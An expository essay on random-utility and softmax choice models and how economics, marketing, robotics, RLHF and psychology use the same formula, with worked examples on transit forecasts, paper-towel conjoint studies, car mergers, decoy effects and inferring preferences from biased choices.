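Economists and roboticists use different models mostly for practical reasons. A roboticist modeling a commuter usually wants to help that one person with a task whose options are already known. An economist modeling the same commuter more often wants to know how a whole city would respond to an option that doesn't exist yet, and how much better off it would make people.

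### Transport

In 1970, planners mostly forecast travel with *gravity models*, which divide a region into zones. The planner counts trips between zones and assumes that traffic between two zones rises with their size and falls with travel time, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden describes two flaws. Adding up trips by zone discards facts such as whether a traveller has a car available, and a gravity model can hardly represent a rerouted bus or a new railway.

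A random-utility model can forecast travel by a new service and can be fitted to data on single trips. It describes each way of travelling by attributes such as cost, journey time and distance from the door, so weights estimated from cars and buses also apply to a train that hasn't opened. Data on single trips are much noisier than zone totals, and the model accounts for that noise with a random term in each option's utility.

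McFadden tested his forecasts on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) and closely predicted its share of work trips. His team interviewed the same travellers again in 1975, when the trains were running, and his article also compares his forecasts with the outcomes for the other ways of getting to work.

| Way of getting to work | Actual share in 1975 | Forecast share | Forecast minus actual, in percentage points |
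|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The forecast for public transport as a whole was too high, at 21.2% compared with an actual 18.4%, and most of that error was in the bus figure. IIA would produce an error in this direction if BART took passengers mainly from buses, because the logit assumes that a new option draws from every existing one in proportion to its share. McFadden's overestimate of how far people would walk would also make the forecast too high.

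BART's own early forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016). Official forecasts elsewhere were slow to improve. Transfers Magazine (2019) reports that in 1989 Don Pickrell compared forecasts with ridership for all ten federally funded rail projects then running in the United States and found the forecasts too high by 65% on average. McFadden's methods had been in print for years by then, but even a good model of noisy choice doesn't help planners who ignore it or give it optimistic assumptions about fares and service.

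Transport researchers have since moved from the plain logit towards nested and mixed logit, because planners mostly want to know where passengers will go when something changes, and the plain logit predicts this badly.

### Marketing

McFadden says economists have since improved their forecasts of demand for new products by asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations. Market researchers call this *choice-based conjoint analysis*. Respondents see a series of menus of hypothetical products and pick one from each.

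*Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) traces the method to Thurstone, who in 1931 proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected that such answers couldn't predict what people would buy, and economists largely ignored this kind of data for the next 40 years.

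Market researchers returned to the idea in the 1970s, but at first they asked people to rate features, and the ratings predicted sales poorly. In 1983, Louviere and two co-authors introduced surveys that imitate shopping, and in 1986 McFadden showed how to analyse them with random-utility models.

Ben-Akiva and colleagues use paper towels as an example. Suppose a simplified study describes towels only by price, strength when wet and brand, and respondents choose from two menus as follows.

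| Towels | Price, menu 1 | Share, menu 1 | Price, menu 2 | Share, menu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, national brand | $4 | 29% | $4 | 37% |
| Strong, store brand | $3 | 43% | $4 | 25% |
| Ordinary, store brand | $2 | 29% | $2 | 37% |

In a logit, the logarithm of the odds between two products equals the difference in their systematic utilities. On menu 2 the two strong towels cost the same and differ only in brand, so the taste weight on the national brand is log(37/25) ≈ 0.4. On menu 1 the national brand costs a dollar more and the log odds fall to −0.4, so each dollar lowers utility by 0.8. The log odds of the strong store-brand towels over the ordinary ones on that menu are 0.4, even though the strong ones cost a dollar more, so strength adds 1.2.

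Menu 1 alone would not have been enough to find the three weights, because it gives only two differences in utility. This is why researchers vary prices and features independently, which real shops rarely do.

*Willingness to pay* for a feature is its weight divided by the weight on price, with the sign reversed. It is 1.2/0.8 = $1.50 for strength and 0.4/0.8 = $0.50 for the brand. NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* lecture slides give this ratio as the general rule. The division removes the noise scale. If respondents had been twice as noisy, every weight would have halved, but strength would still be worth $1.50. Researchers can therefore compare willingness to pay across studies even though they can't compare the weights.

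Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show that the usual calculation of the ratio becomes unreliable when the data give only an imprecise estimate of the price weight. For example, if the estimated price weight of −0.8 had a standard error of 0.4, a true value of −0.05 would be less than two standard errors away, and at that value strength would be worth $24. The ratio has no finite variance because the estimate's normal distribution includes values arbitrarily close to zero.

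Commercial studies have more features, and each respondent usually sees many menus. Analysts can therefore fit a mixed logit, which estimates how tastes vary and gives a rough set of weights for each respondent. A company needs these estimates if it wants to sell one towel to people who care about strength and another to people who care about price, because a single set of weights would hide the difference between the two groups.

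The main doubt about conjoint analysis is whether people choose in a survey as they would in a shop. Ben-Akiva and colleagues think its record with consumer products is good enough to identify some of the conditions under which it works. They are more cautious about *contingent valuation*, in which environmental economists ask people what they would pay for something like access to a forest, because most of these goods aren't sold, so the answers can't be checked against sales.

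Health researchers call the same kind of survey a *discrete choice experiment* and explain the noise in random-utility terms. *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation*, a study in Sichuan, attributes it to unobserved influences and measurement error. *HIV self-testing preferences among adolescent girls and young women*, a study in Uganda, attributes it to factors missing from the model or to randomness in people's decisions. The Uganda study's explanation allows for both unobserved tastes and mistakes, a distinction that matters little to a clinic that only wants to know which service people will use.

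Supermarkets don't need to ask shoppers hypothetical questions, because checkout scanners record what people buy. In 1983, Peter Guadagni and John Little fitted a logit to 32 weeks of ground coffee purchases by 100 households and used it to predict the purchases of 100 others. Their systematic utility included the price, any promotion, and a measure of each household's loyalty to the brand, based on its past purchases. The loyalty measure captures some of the differences in taste that a mixed logit would model, since people who have bought a brand before tend to like it. But it also captures habit, and a price cut that wins a customer for one week has a lasting benefit only if buying the brand forms a habit.

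### Language models as survey respondents

Conjoint surveys are expensive, so market researchers have tried surveying language models instead. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) gave conjoint menus mainly to GPT-3.5 Turbo, collected dozens of answers to each question, and estimated willingness to pay as they would from human answers. This worked better than asking the model directly what a feature was worth. They compared the results with an earlier human study and five surveys of their own, and found the estimates realistic in size. In a study of laptops, the model's values for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human ones, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026).

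*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives a less favourable account of an earlier version of this work, in which the untuned model's estimates were often inaccurate or even had the wrong sign. Training the model further on human conjoint data from the same product category made them more accurate. Brand and colleagues found that this also helped with features that weren't in the training surveys, but not with new product categories or differences between customer groups. A later version of their abstract recommends using language models to supplement human studies, not replace them.

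In political science, language models have also had trouble reproducing differences between people. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies with five language models, giving each simulated respondent a real respondent's demographic details and the same menus. The models often matched how popular each feature was overall, and sometimes whether it raised or lowered a profile's chances of being chosen. They did poorly on the size of those effects, differences between subgroups and individual choices, and the results varied from model to model.

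The six studies are well known, so the models may have seen the results in training, which should have made them look better than they are. But Hung and colleagues deliberately left out the most advanced models, and the five they tested all date from 2024 or 2025.

Another recurring fault is that the simulated answers vary too little, as *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) points out. If the simulated respondents differed from real ones only in being less noisy, every weight would rise by the same factor, so willingness to pay would still be right but the forecast shares would be wrong. Doubling all the weights in the towel example raises the strong store brand's share on menu 1 from 43% to 53%. If the model gives everyone the typical person's tastes, the analyst also loses the variation that a mixed logit is supposed to measure.

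Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, cite evidence that better prompts don't remove the gap between simulated and human responses. In one study they describe, GPT-4 was much more impatient than human participants. They combine a small human sample with a large simulated one and correct for the bias. *Synthetic Personalities* reports efficiency gains of 25% to 80% from this method in two conjoint studies.

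### Demand and mergers

Economists who study whole industries often have data only on each product's price, features and market share, not on individuals. *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), by Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes, shows how to estimate a random-utility model from such data. Its sample has 2,217 combinations of car model and year from the American market between 1971 and 1990.

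With the plain logit, we can calculate utilities directly from market shares. If we give buying no car a systematic utility of 0, a car model's systematic utility is the log of the ratio between the share of households that buy it and the share that buy no car. If 10% of households buy a car model and 70% buy no car, that model's systematic utility is log(0.10/0.70) ≈ −1.95.

If households have different taste weights, no such formula exists, so a computer searches for the utilities. It starts with an estimate of each car's average utility, averages the choice probabilities over many simulated households, and compares the predicted shares with the actual shares. If a car's predicted share is 8% and its actual share is 10%, the computer raises the estimate by log(10/8) ≈ 0.22 and repeats the comparison. Berry and his co-authors proved that repeating this step always leads to the one set of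 utilities that reproduces every share exactly.

The next step is to explain those utilities using price, size, power and other recorded features. The part these features don't explain is the car's unobserved quality, such as its styling or reputation. Better cars cost more, so a simple regression that leaves out this quality underestimates how much high prices deter buyers.

To separate the effect of price from that of quality, the method uses facts that affect a car's price but not its own quality, such as how many similar cars its rivals sell. Without this correction, a plain logit implied that the makers of 1,494 of the 2,217 cars could have raised prices and earned more revenue while building fewer cars, which a profit-maximising firm would already have done. With it, the number fell to 22.

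The variation in tastes determines where customers go when a price rises, which is the central question in a merger. Suppose small cars A and B and large car L each have 10% of the market, and the remaining 70% of households buy nothing. A plain logit fits these shares, and so does a model with two equal-sized groups of households. In the first group, 19% buy A, 19% buy B and 1% buy L. In the second, 1% buy A, 1% buy B and 19% buy L. If all households are equally sensitive to price, the customers A loses after a small price increase divide as follows.

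| Model | To small car B | To large car L | To no car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| Two groups | 22% | 2% | 76% |

If the makers of A and B merge and raise the price of A, some of the customers who leave A will buy B instead. At a profit of $5,000 on each B, the merged firm recovers about $560 per customer who leaves A under the plain logit, and about $1,100 under the model with two groups. This gives the firm the same reason to raise the price of A as if each A cost that much more to build. For a merger between A and L, the figures are $560 under the plain logit and only about $120 under the model with two groups. A competition authority that used the plain logit would treat both mergers alike, although the merger of A and B is far more likely to raise prices.

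Market shares from a single year can't show which model is right, because both models fit them exactly. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to see shares change as cars enter and leave the market or prices shift, which is one reason the study used twenty years of data.

The car study found a large gap between the models. Only about one household in ten buys a new car in a given year, so the plain logit predicts that about 90% of the customers who leave any car buy nothing. In the model with varied tastes, the figure was 27% for a Mazda 323 and 10% for a BMW 735i.

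### Putting a value on a menu

Economists also want to know how much a change is worth to people. Bierlaire's *Forecasting* defines *consumer surplus* as the difference between what someone is willing to pay for a good and what they pay, and mentions emissions rules and public transport investment among the policies that analysts judge by it. In a logit, expected consumer surplus is the log of the summed exponentials of the options' utilities, divided by the marginal utility of income, which is how much one more dollar adds to utility. Adding the same constant to every menu's surplus does not change comparisons between menus.

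With β = 1, the commuter's menu of a train at 2, a car at 1 and a bus at 0 has a value of 2.41 on the random-utility reading. If the train line closes, the value drops to 1.31. If a dollar is worth 0.5 units of utility to her, she loses 1.09/0.5 ≈ $2.19 per trip. If the noise in her choices is read as mistakes, only her average systematic utility counts, and it falls by 0.84, or $1.69 per trip. For a line with 10,000 such travellers a day, the estimated benefit of keeping the line is about $5,000 a day higher on the random-utility reading.

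Economists favor random-utility models in large part because these models justify using the log-sum formula to measure welfare. The formula measures the chooser's welfare only if she gets the utility of her shocks, as random-utility models assume. A roboticist who calls the same probabilities Boltzmann-rational has no such reason to count the shocks toward her welfare.

### Robots that learn from people

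The Boltzmann rule became standard in inverse reinforcement learning partly because it is easy to specify for large sets of options. A robot that learns by demonstration usually has a few examples from one person, and it has to work out what she wants and then do the task itself, often in a slightly different setting. There are usually infinitely many movements she could have made. A correlated probit would need a correlation for every pair of them, while the Boltzmann rule needs only a reward function and β. The rule also applies directly to expected reward, which is convenient when actions have uncertain results.

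Boltzmann rationality also covers many kinds of behaviour besides demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues call these *reward-rational choices*, and show that a researcher can treat a new kind of feedback the same way by specifying the set of options the person had and a *grounding*, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The grounding is needed because a robot can calculate the reward of a movement but not of a sentence or a shove.

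When someone pushes a robot's arm, for instance, the options are all the pushes she could have given, and the grounding maps each push to a version of the robot's planned path that is smoothly bent to fit it. When she gives an instruction, the options are the things she could have said, and the grounding maps each one to a random choice among the movements that would satisfy it. A tidy row of shoes by the door also counts as evidence, since someone must have preferred it that way and made the effort.

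Suppose a robot can cross a room over a rug, or around it to the left or right. The robot thinks its owner is equally likely to mind it crossing the rug or not to care. If she minds, crossing the rug has reward −2, and every other reward is zero. She says "stay off the rug". If the only other thing she might have said was "go any way you like", the two instructions have expected rewards of 0 and −0.67 if she minds, averaged over the paths each allows. With β = 1, she would say "stay off the rug" 66% of the time if she minded and 50% if she didn't, so the robot's belief that she minds rises from 50% to 57%. If the alternative was "go over the rug", it rises to 64%.

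Nobody observes which alternatives the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about them can make the robot infer the wrong reward. A transport survey has a similar problem when it lists a bus that the traveller has never heard of, but the analyst can at least ask which options she knew about.

### Training language models on comparisons

RLHF uses the same reward formula as robotics, but its data come from many people, as a market researcher's do. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student asking how to email a professor about a late assignment. One response offers a polite apology and a new deadline, while the other tells the student to just say they were busy.

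Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from Gumbel shocks. If the reward model scores the polite response 1.2 and the rude one 0.4, it predicts that raters choose the polite one 69% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. In this example, −log P is 0.37 if the rater chose the polite response and 1.17 if she chose the rude one. Transport analysts fit their taste weights by the same maximum-likelihood method.

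Developers then train the language model to get a high reward, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is again a softmax, with the same form as the information-cost formula, where the defaults are the original probabilities and β is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave the polite response 10% of the time and the rude one 90%, and their rewards are 2 and 0, a penalty strength of 1 brings the polite response to 45%. This β need not be related to the β in the first stage, because the first-stage formula describes how people choose and this one is a design decision about how the system should respond.

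Pairwise comparisons suit RLHF because people find them easy to judge and because, as Xu and colleagues showed, larger sets can split the vote among similar responses. Using one reward function for everyone is harder to justify, although Koyejo notes that most machine learning applications pool data across individuals. Pooling does no harm when a robot has one owner, but a chatbot serves millions of people who disagree. However, collecting one comparison from each of many raters is cheaper than collecting the series of comparisons from each person that a mixed logit needs.

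### How people infer each other's preferences

Psychologists combine both traditions to study how people work out what others want. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) propose that young children reason as though they were fitting a mixed logit. The researchers derive the softmax formula by assuming that an option's hidden features have Gumbel-distributed utilities, and point out that psychologists know the same formula as the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

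They tested the idea against an earlier experiment with children aged three and four. Each child watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys, then chose which of three toys to give it. Each child did this twice, with different objects each time. On average, the children chose the kind of toy the puppet had taken 0.96 times out of two when the box held only that kind, 1.29 times when half the toys were that kind, and 1.67 times when only 18% were.

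The formula explains why choosing the rarest toy gives the strongest evidence of a preference. If the puppet had no preference, it would draw five red discs in a row from the 18% box about once in 5,300 tries. If red discs had a utility of 2 and the others 0, with β = 1, it would do so 9% of the time, about 480 times as often. The factor is 17 for the half-and-half box and 1 for the box with only red discs, where the puppet had no choice. These factors depend on counting every toy as a separate option, because someone who saw only two options, red and blue, would learn the same from both mixed boxes. Counting identical items separately makes softmax fail in the red and blue bus example, but here it fits the children's judgements.

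Lucas and colleagues also explain a change in children's behavior between 14 and 18 months of age. In a study by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked the child for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69% of the 18-month-olds' offers.

In the model, a child starts by assuming that everyone has the same tastes. Family members mostly like similar things, so the child needs to see many of their choices before rejecting that assumption. The younger children behave like an analyst who pools everyone's data, and the older ones like an analyst who has switched to mixed logit. More recent work describes the same inference in machine-learning terms. For example, *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* models someone who decides whom to copy by working backwards from other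 people's Boltzmann-rational choices.

### Games

In a game, each player's best action depends on what the others do, so noise in one player's choices changes the others' incentives. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player chooses noisily according to expected payoffs that correctly account for the other players' noise. With Gumbel shocks, each player follows the softmax rule.

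Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher gets 9 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails. Her opponent gets 1 if the choices differ. All other payoffs are 0. In a Nash equilibrium, where nobody makes mistakes, the opponent chooses heads only 10% of the time, and the matcher chooses heads half the time. She would still do so if her prize for matching on heads were 1 or 1,000, because her equilibrium probability depends only on making her opponent indifferent between heads and tails. Adding noise to the players' choices changes this prediction.

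| β | Matcher chooses heads | Opponent chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% |
| Very large | 50% | 10% |

Noise keeps the opponent choosing heads more often than he should, which makes heads attractive to the matcher. Real players behave more like the middle rows. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported a one-shot game of this kind in 2001. Raising one payoff from 80 to 320 cents increased the share of players choosing the row with that payoff from 48% to 96%, although the Nash prediction didn't change.

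The noise can be read as mistakes, which players make and expect others to make. It can also be read as a private taste for heads or tails that day, which the other player can't see and to which each player responds perfectly. Game theorists mostly choose the softmax version of quantal response equilibrium because it makes definite predictions. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that if an analyst can choose any distribution of shocks, some quantal response equilibrium fits whatever people do in a single game.

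### Language models as choosers

Economists have recently applied random-utility models to language models. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a *logit*, applies softmax to the scores, and draws a token from the resulting probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a random-utility model with Gumbel shocks. The scores are the systematic utilities, and the *temperature* setting, equal to 1/β, is the size of the shocks. If a model is choosing between two options and one option's label scores 2 higher, it picks that option 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% at temperature 0.5.

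When an AI model's internals are public, researchers can read its utilities directly instead of inferring them from choices. Buchanan and Foster did this for some models and used repeated choices for commercial ones. They asked twelve models in all to choose between investments described by their average return and standard deviation. A typical choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster used a utility function in which risk aversion enters linearly, to avoid the reversal that Apesteguia and Ballester found. Further training could also give an open model a chosen level of risk aversion.

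The language models ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect. But moving an option to a different position could change its utility, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change the odds between the other two, which violates IIA. This can happen even though the models choose by softmax, because a language model recalculates its scores from the whole prompt, so a new option can change the scores of the old ones. Softmax describes the choice in each prompt exactly, but a random-utility model also requires utilities that don't depend on the menu, and the language models often fail that condition.

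Buchanan and Foster required each answer to be a single token, so the models could not reason first. Current models often reason at length before they choose, which may make their choices either more or less consistent than those in the study.

### One formula under several names

The fields have so many names for the same things that they look further apart than they are.

| Choice modelling | Machine learning and robotics |
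|---|---|
| Utility | Reward |
| Multinomial logit | Softmax or Boltzmann rule |
| Binary logit | Bradley–Terry model |
| Rank-ordered or "exploded" logit | Plackett–Luce model |
| Inverse of the noise scale | Rationality parameter β, or inverse temperature |
| Log-sum, or inclusive value | Soft value function |

In the Plackett–Luce model, a person ranks options from best to worst by making a softmax choice from the full set, then another from those that remain, and so on. Koyejo points out that econometricians developed the model separately around 1980.

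The same label can also cover different models within a field. Two marketing studies may both report a "random-utility model" when one fits a plain logit to all respondents and the other a mixed logit. The plain logit assumes IIA and the same taste weights for everyone, as does a standard RLHF reward model applied to more than two responses. Fitting a plain logit to choices between two paper towels maximises the same likelihood as training a reward model on pairs of chatbot answers.

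Unlike the reward model, the towel study includes a price. Dividing the other weights by the price weight cancels the noise scale and converts them to dollars, which a regulator or a shop can add up across people. Raters in RLHF pay nothing for either answer, so a reward of 0.8 has no unit except the noise in their choices. A developer can't tell from the reward whether the better answer is worth a cent or a hundred dollars to the reader.

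## What does neither model explain, and how much does a wrong noise model distort inferred preferences?

Sometimes people choose an option more often after a new rival joins the menu. No random-utility model can produce this, because all of them, softmax included, obey regularity. Formally, if menu N contains everything on menu M and more, then for every option x on M

P(x from N) ≤ P(x from M).

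If x has the highest total utility on N, it also has the highest on M, because M contains only some of the same alternatives and utilities don't depend on the menu. So x is at least as likely to have the highest total utility on M as on N.

Regularity is a much weaker condition than IIA. A commuter who splits her old bus trips between a red and a blue bus violates IIA but not regularity. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, quote Luce's remark from 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. They also cite an exception that Corbin and Marley described in 1974. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish on a menu becomes more likely to order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. Her rule is sensible, but it makes the appeal of a dish depend on what else is on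 the menu.

### The attraction effect

Huber and colleagues looked for violations that don't need such a rule. They asked 153 business students to choose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets, each described by two attributes. Every menu had a *target* and a *competitor*, each better than the other on one attribute. Some menus also had a *decoy*, which was no better than the target on either attribute and worse on at least one, but better than the competitor on one. In the beer question, the target cost 80 cents less than the competitor, which scored 20 points higher for quality. One decoy cost more than the target and was no higher in quality.

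Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but they changed what people chose. One of the cars got 44% of choices without a decoy and 66% with a decoy of its own. Under regularity, adding an option can only lower that share or leave it the same.

The effect was weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students answered again without the decoys, and the target's share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues think this comparison understates the effect because many students repeated their earlier answers. One of their explanations for the effect is that a decoy widens the range of the attribute on which the target is weak, so the competitor's advantage looks smaller.

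Other researchers found this *attraction effect* in dozens of later studies, but most of them also described every option with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, varied how they presented the options. In one experiment, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of $30. Some saw the chances as percentages and others as shaded areas on a wheel.

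| Choice | How people learned about the options | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Rating of picture quality | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Sample picture | 53% | 35% |
| Grape or cherry drink | Tasting, with watered-down grape as the decoy | 53% | 39% |

The falls in the last two rows were not quite statistically significant, and the fall for televisions disappeared in a larger online test. Overall, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five cases with purely numerical descriptions, and in two of five where numbers came with a picture or a verbal description. The effect appeared in none of the 27 cases where people could experience at least one attribute directly.

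They also repeated earlier studies with larger samples. In a 2004 study, the share of 59 MBA students choosing a magazine's print-and-web subscription rose from 43% to 72% when a print-only subscription at the same price was added. In the repeat, the share fell from 26% to 23% among picnickers and from 25% to 21% among about 2,000 internet users.

The effect is real, but it occurs under narrower conditions than its fame suggests. Castillo found an effect about half as large as earlier work had reported and showed that random error can't explain it. Violations of regularity were rarer than violations of a stricter consistency condition.

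The *Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* reports that definitions of these effects conflict across the literature, which causes part of the confusion. Suppose the target and competitor each get 50% of choices, then a decoy is added and takes 10%, leaving the target with 48% and the competitor with 42%. The target has gained relative to the competitor, which refutes softmax. But neither share has risen, so some other random-utility model could fit.

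Conjoint surveys describe products in numbers, and the attraction effect is most reliable with numerical descriptions. An analyst who includes clearly inferior products in the menus therefore risks overestimating the appeal of similar but better products.

### Stable preferences behind unstable choices

The attraction effect is compatible with stable preferences. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu et al., 2024) uses a cognitive model in which a person has a fixed utility function but perceives each option's utility imprecisely. The person also judges, with occasional errors, which of two options is better on each attribute, then uses both kinds of evidence to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

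In this model, a decoy helps the target because the target clearly beats it, which is evidence that the target is good. The competitor has no such evidence in its favour. Adding an option changes what the chooser believes about the others, so the model can violate regularity.

The model has no simple formula for its choice probabilities, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. On four sets of human choices, they compared softmax with the cognitive model, the *linear context logit* (a softmax whose taste weights shift with the average attributes of the menu), and a combination of that idea with the cognitive model. The first four rows of the table show how much each model reduced total −log P, relative to softmax, on choices left out of the fitting.

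| | Softmax | Linear context logit | Cognitive model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 0% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Two voting districts | 0% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Six cars | 0% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Three rental properties | 0% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Pairs of districts in the right order | 58% | 64% | 81% | 76% |

The last row reports a test of the inferred preferences. In the district data, people chose which of two voting districts looked more compact, and small groups separately ranked six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues inferred a utility function from the paired choices under each model and compared its rankings with those of the groups. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.162 for softmax and 0.622 for the cognitive model. These values correspond to the percentages in the table.

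The linear context logit predicted the district choices better than the cognitive model did, but recovered a less accurate ranking. A model that fits choices well can therefore still infer preferences poorly. This evidence comes from only six sets of rankings, which were probably noisy, and the fitting for this test also used prior assumptions about the cognitive model's parameters. Every menu had two options, so decoys can't explain the difference in ranking accuracy. The cognitive model's better ranking must come from its account of how people compare attributes, or from those prior assumptions.

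De Peuter and colleagues also simulated a short interview with each of 75 people from the rental study, picking the most informative of that person's recorded questions one at a time. The cognitive model predicted the person's other choices better than softmax from the first answer to the 25th and last. It did worse on the cars, probably because the data contained too few different menus to train the neural networks.

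### Wrong noise and systematic bias

A wrong noise distribution usually distorts the gaps between utilities more than their order. If the shocks are independent and share one distribution, the option with the highest systematic utility gets the largest share, whatever the shape of that distribution. Suppose the commuter's shocks are normal and an analyst fits softmax to her choices among the train, car and bus. The analyst infers that the train beats the car by about 0.9 and the bus by about 2.1, when the true gaps are 1 and 2. With near-duplicate options or varied tastes, a different option can get the largest share, because the shocks are no longer independent and identically distributed.

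A systematic bias can reverse the inferred order of preferences even when the noise model is right. Suppose the bus is better than the car by 1 for a commuter, but only because finding a parking space lowers the car's utility by 2, and she always forgets about parking when she decides. She acts as if the car were better by 1, so with β = 1 she drives on 73% of days. An observer who knows β but not the bias starts out thinking it equally likely that the car is better by 1 and that the bus is better by 1. After seven drives and three bus rides, the observer is 98% sure that the car is better.

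The observer's belief in the truth has dropped from 50% to 2%, and more data would lower it further. An observer who knows that the chooser ignores parking can subtract its cost, and even an estimate of 1.5 instead of 2 gives the right order.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this distortion with simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check an inference against it. They created biased planners by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some planners ignored everything beyond a few steps, some expected good luck too often, some overestimated their control over chance, and some weighed losses and gains unequally.

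Each planner acted in 20 small random decision problems with 10 states and two actions. An observer watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to 64 possible reward functions. The score was −log of the final probability of the true reward function, so lower is better. A uniform belief over all 64 scores 4.16.

An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality for every planner did far worse at inferring preferences than one who used the correct model of each bias, and sometimes ended up with estimates worse than the prior belief. The gap between the right and the wrong model was also much larger than the differences between biases. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated driving task.

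Their Boltzmann observer always used β = 10, which probably makes its errors worse because a high β makes an observer confident. In the parking example, an observer with β = 0.1 would be only 60% sure of the wrong answer after the same ten days. A low β makes the error smaller, but the belief still moves in the wrong direction.

In many cases it was enough for the observer to know the type of bias, even if they had its strength wrong. An observer who modelled a short-sighted person with the wrong kind of short-sightedness still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

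Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make people's preferences easier to infer, provided that the observer models it correctly. At the right strength, every type of bias except the unequal weighing of losses and gains led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. In the driving task, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars however much she cared about speed, so the observer could learn almost nothing from her behaviour about which of four reward settings she had. It typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, the same as a guess. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the probability rose to about 50%. This advantage is hard to use in practice, because real people have a mix of biases that nobody has fully described.

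### Inferring preferences without a noise distribution

If the shocks can have a different distribution for each option, choice frequencies may not show which of two options has the higher average utility. Suppose the bus is always worth 0 to the commuter, while the car is worth 1 on four days in five and −9 on the fifth, when the motorway jams. She checks the traffic before she leaves, so she drives on 80% of days, and a softmax fit gives the car an advantage of log 4 ≈ 1.39. But the car's average utility is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so if she had to commit to one option for a year, she should take the bus.

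Her choices show only which option was better each day. If a traffic jam lowered the car's utility to −2 instead of −9, the car would be better on average, but she would choose as before. The pooled reward had the same problem with a minority who strongly disliked a response, except that here the variation is between days instead of people.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times to recover some of the missing information. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If response time depends only on the size of the utility gap at the time of the choice, the quickest choices are those with the largest gaps.

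Their condition for concluding that the car is better on average, with no assumption about the noise, is that the drives are ahead at every cutoff. Among all days, the share on which she has chosen the car within one second must be at least as high as the share on which she has chosen the bus within one second, and the same must hold for two seconds, three seconds and so on. It works because the average utility gap d between car and bus equals

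∫ ( Pr[d > s] − Pr[d < −s] ) ds

over all s above zero. Each cutoff in time corresponds to one value of s, so if the drives are never behind, no part of the integral is negative.

| Car's utility on a jammed day | Car's average utility | Days she drives | Her quickest choices | Conclusion from response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.7 | 80% | Car | Car is better |
| −2 | +0.4 | 80% | Bus | None |
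| −9 | −1.0 | 80% | Bus | None |

In the second row the car really is better, so the condition can miss a true preference, but it won't indicate a false one as long as the assumption about response times holds. That assumption fails if she taps one option out of habit, because habitual taps are quick even when the gap is small. If the noise is symmetric, the option chosen more often is the better one, and Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that response times can then reveal preferences between options the analyst has never seen compared.

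*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies random utility to RLHF without assuming Gumbel noise. The probability that a rater prefers the first of two responses is Φ(r₁ − r₂), where Φ is the *link*, an increasing curve that converts a reward gap into a probability. Kallus estimates Φ from the data instead of fixing it as the logistic curve, as softmax does.

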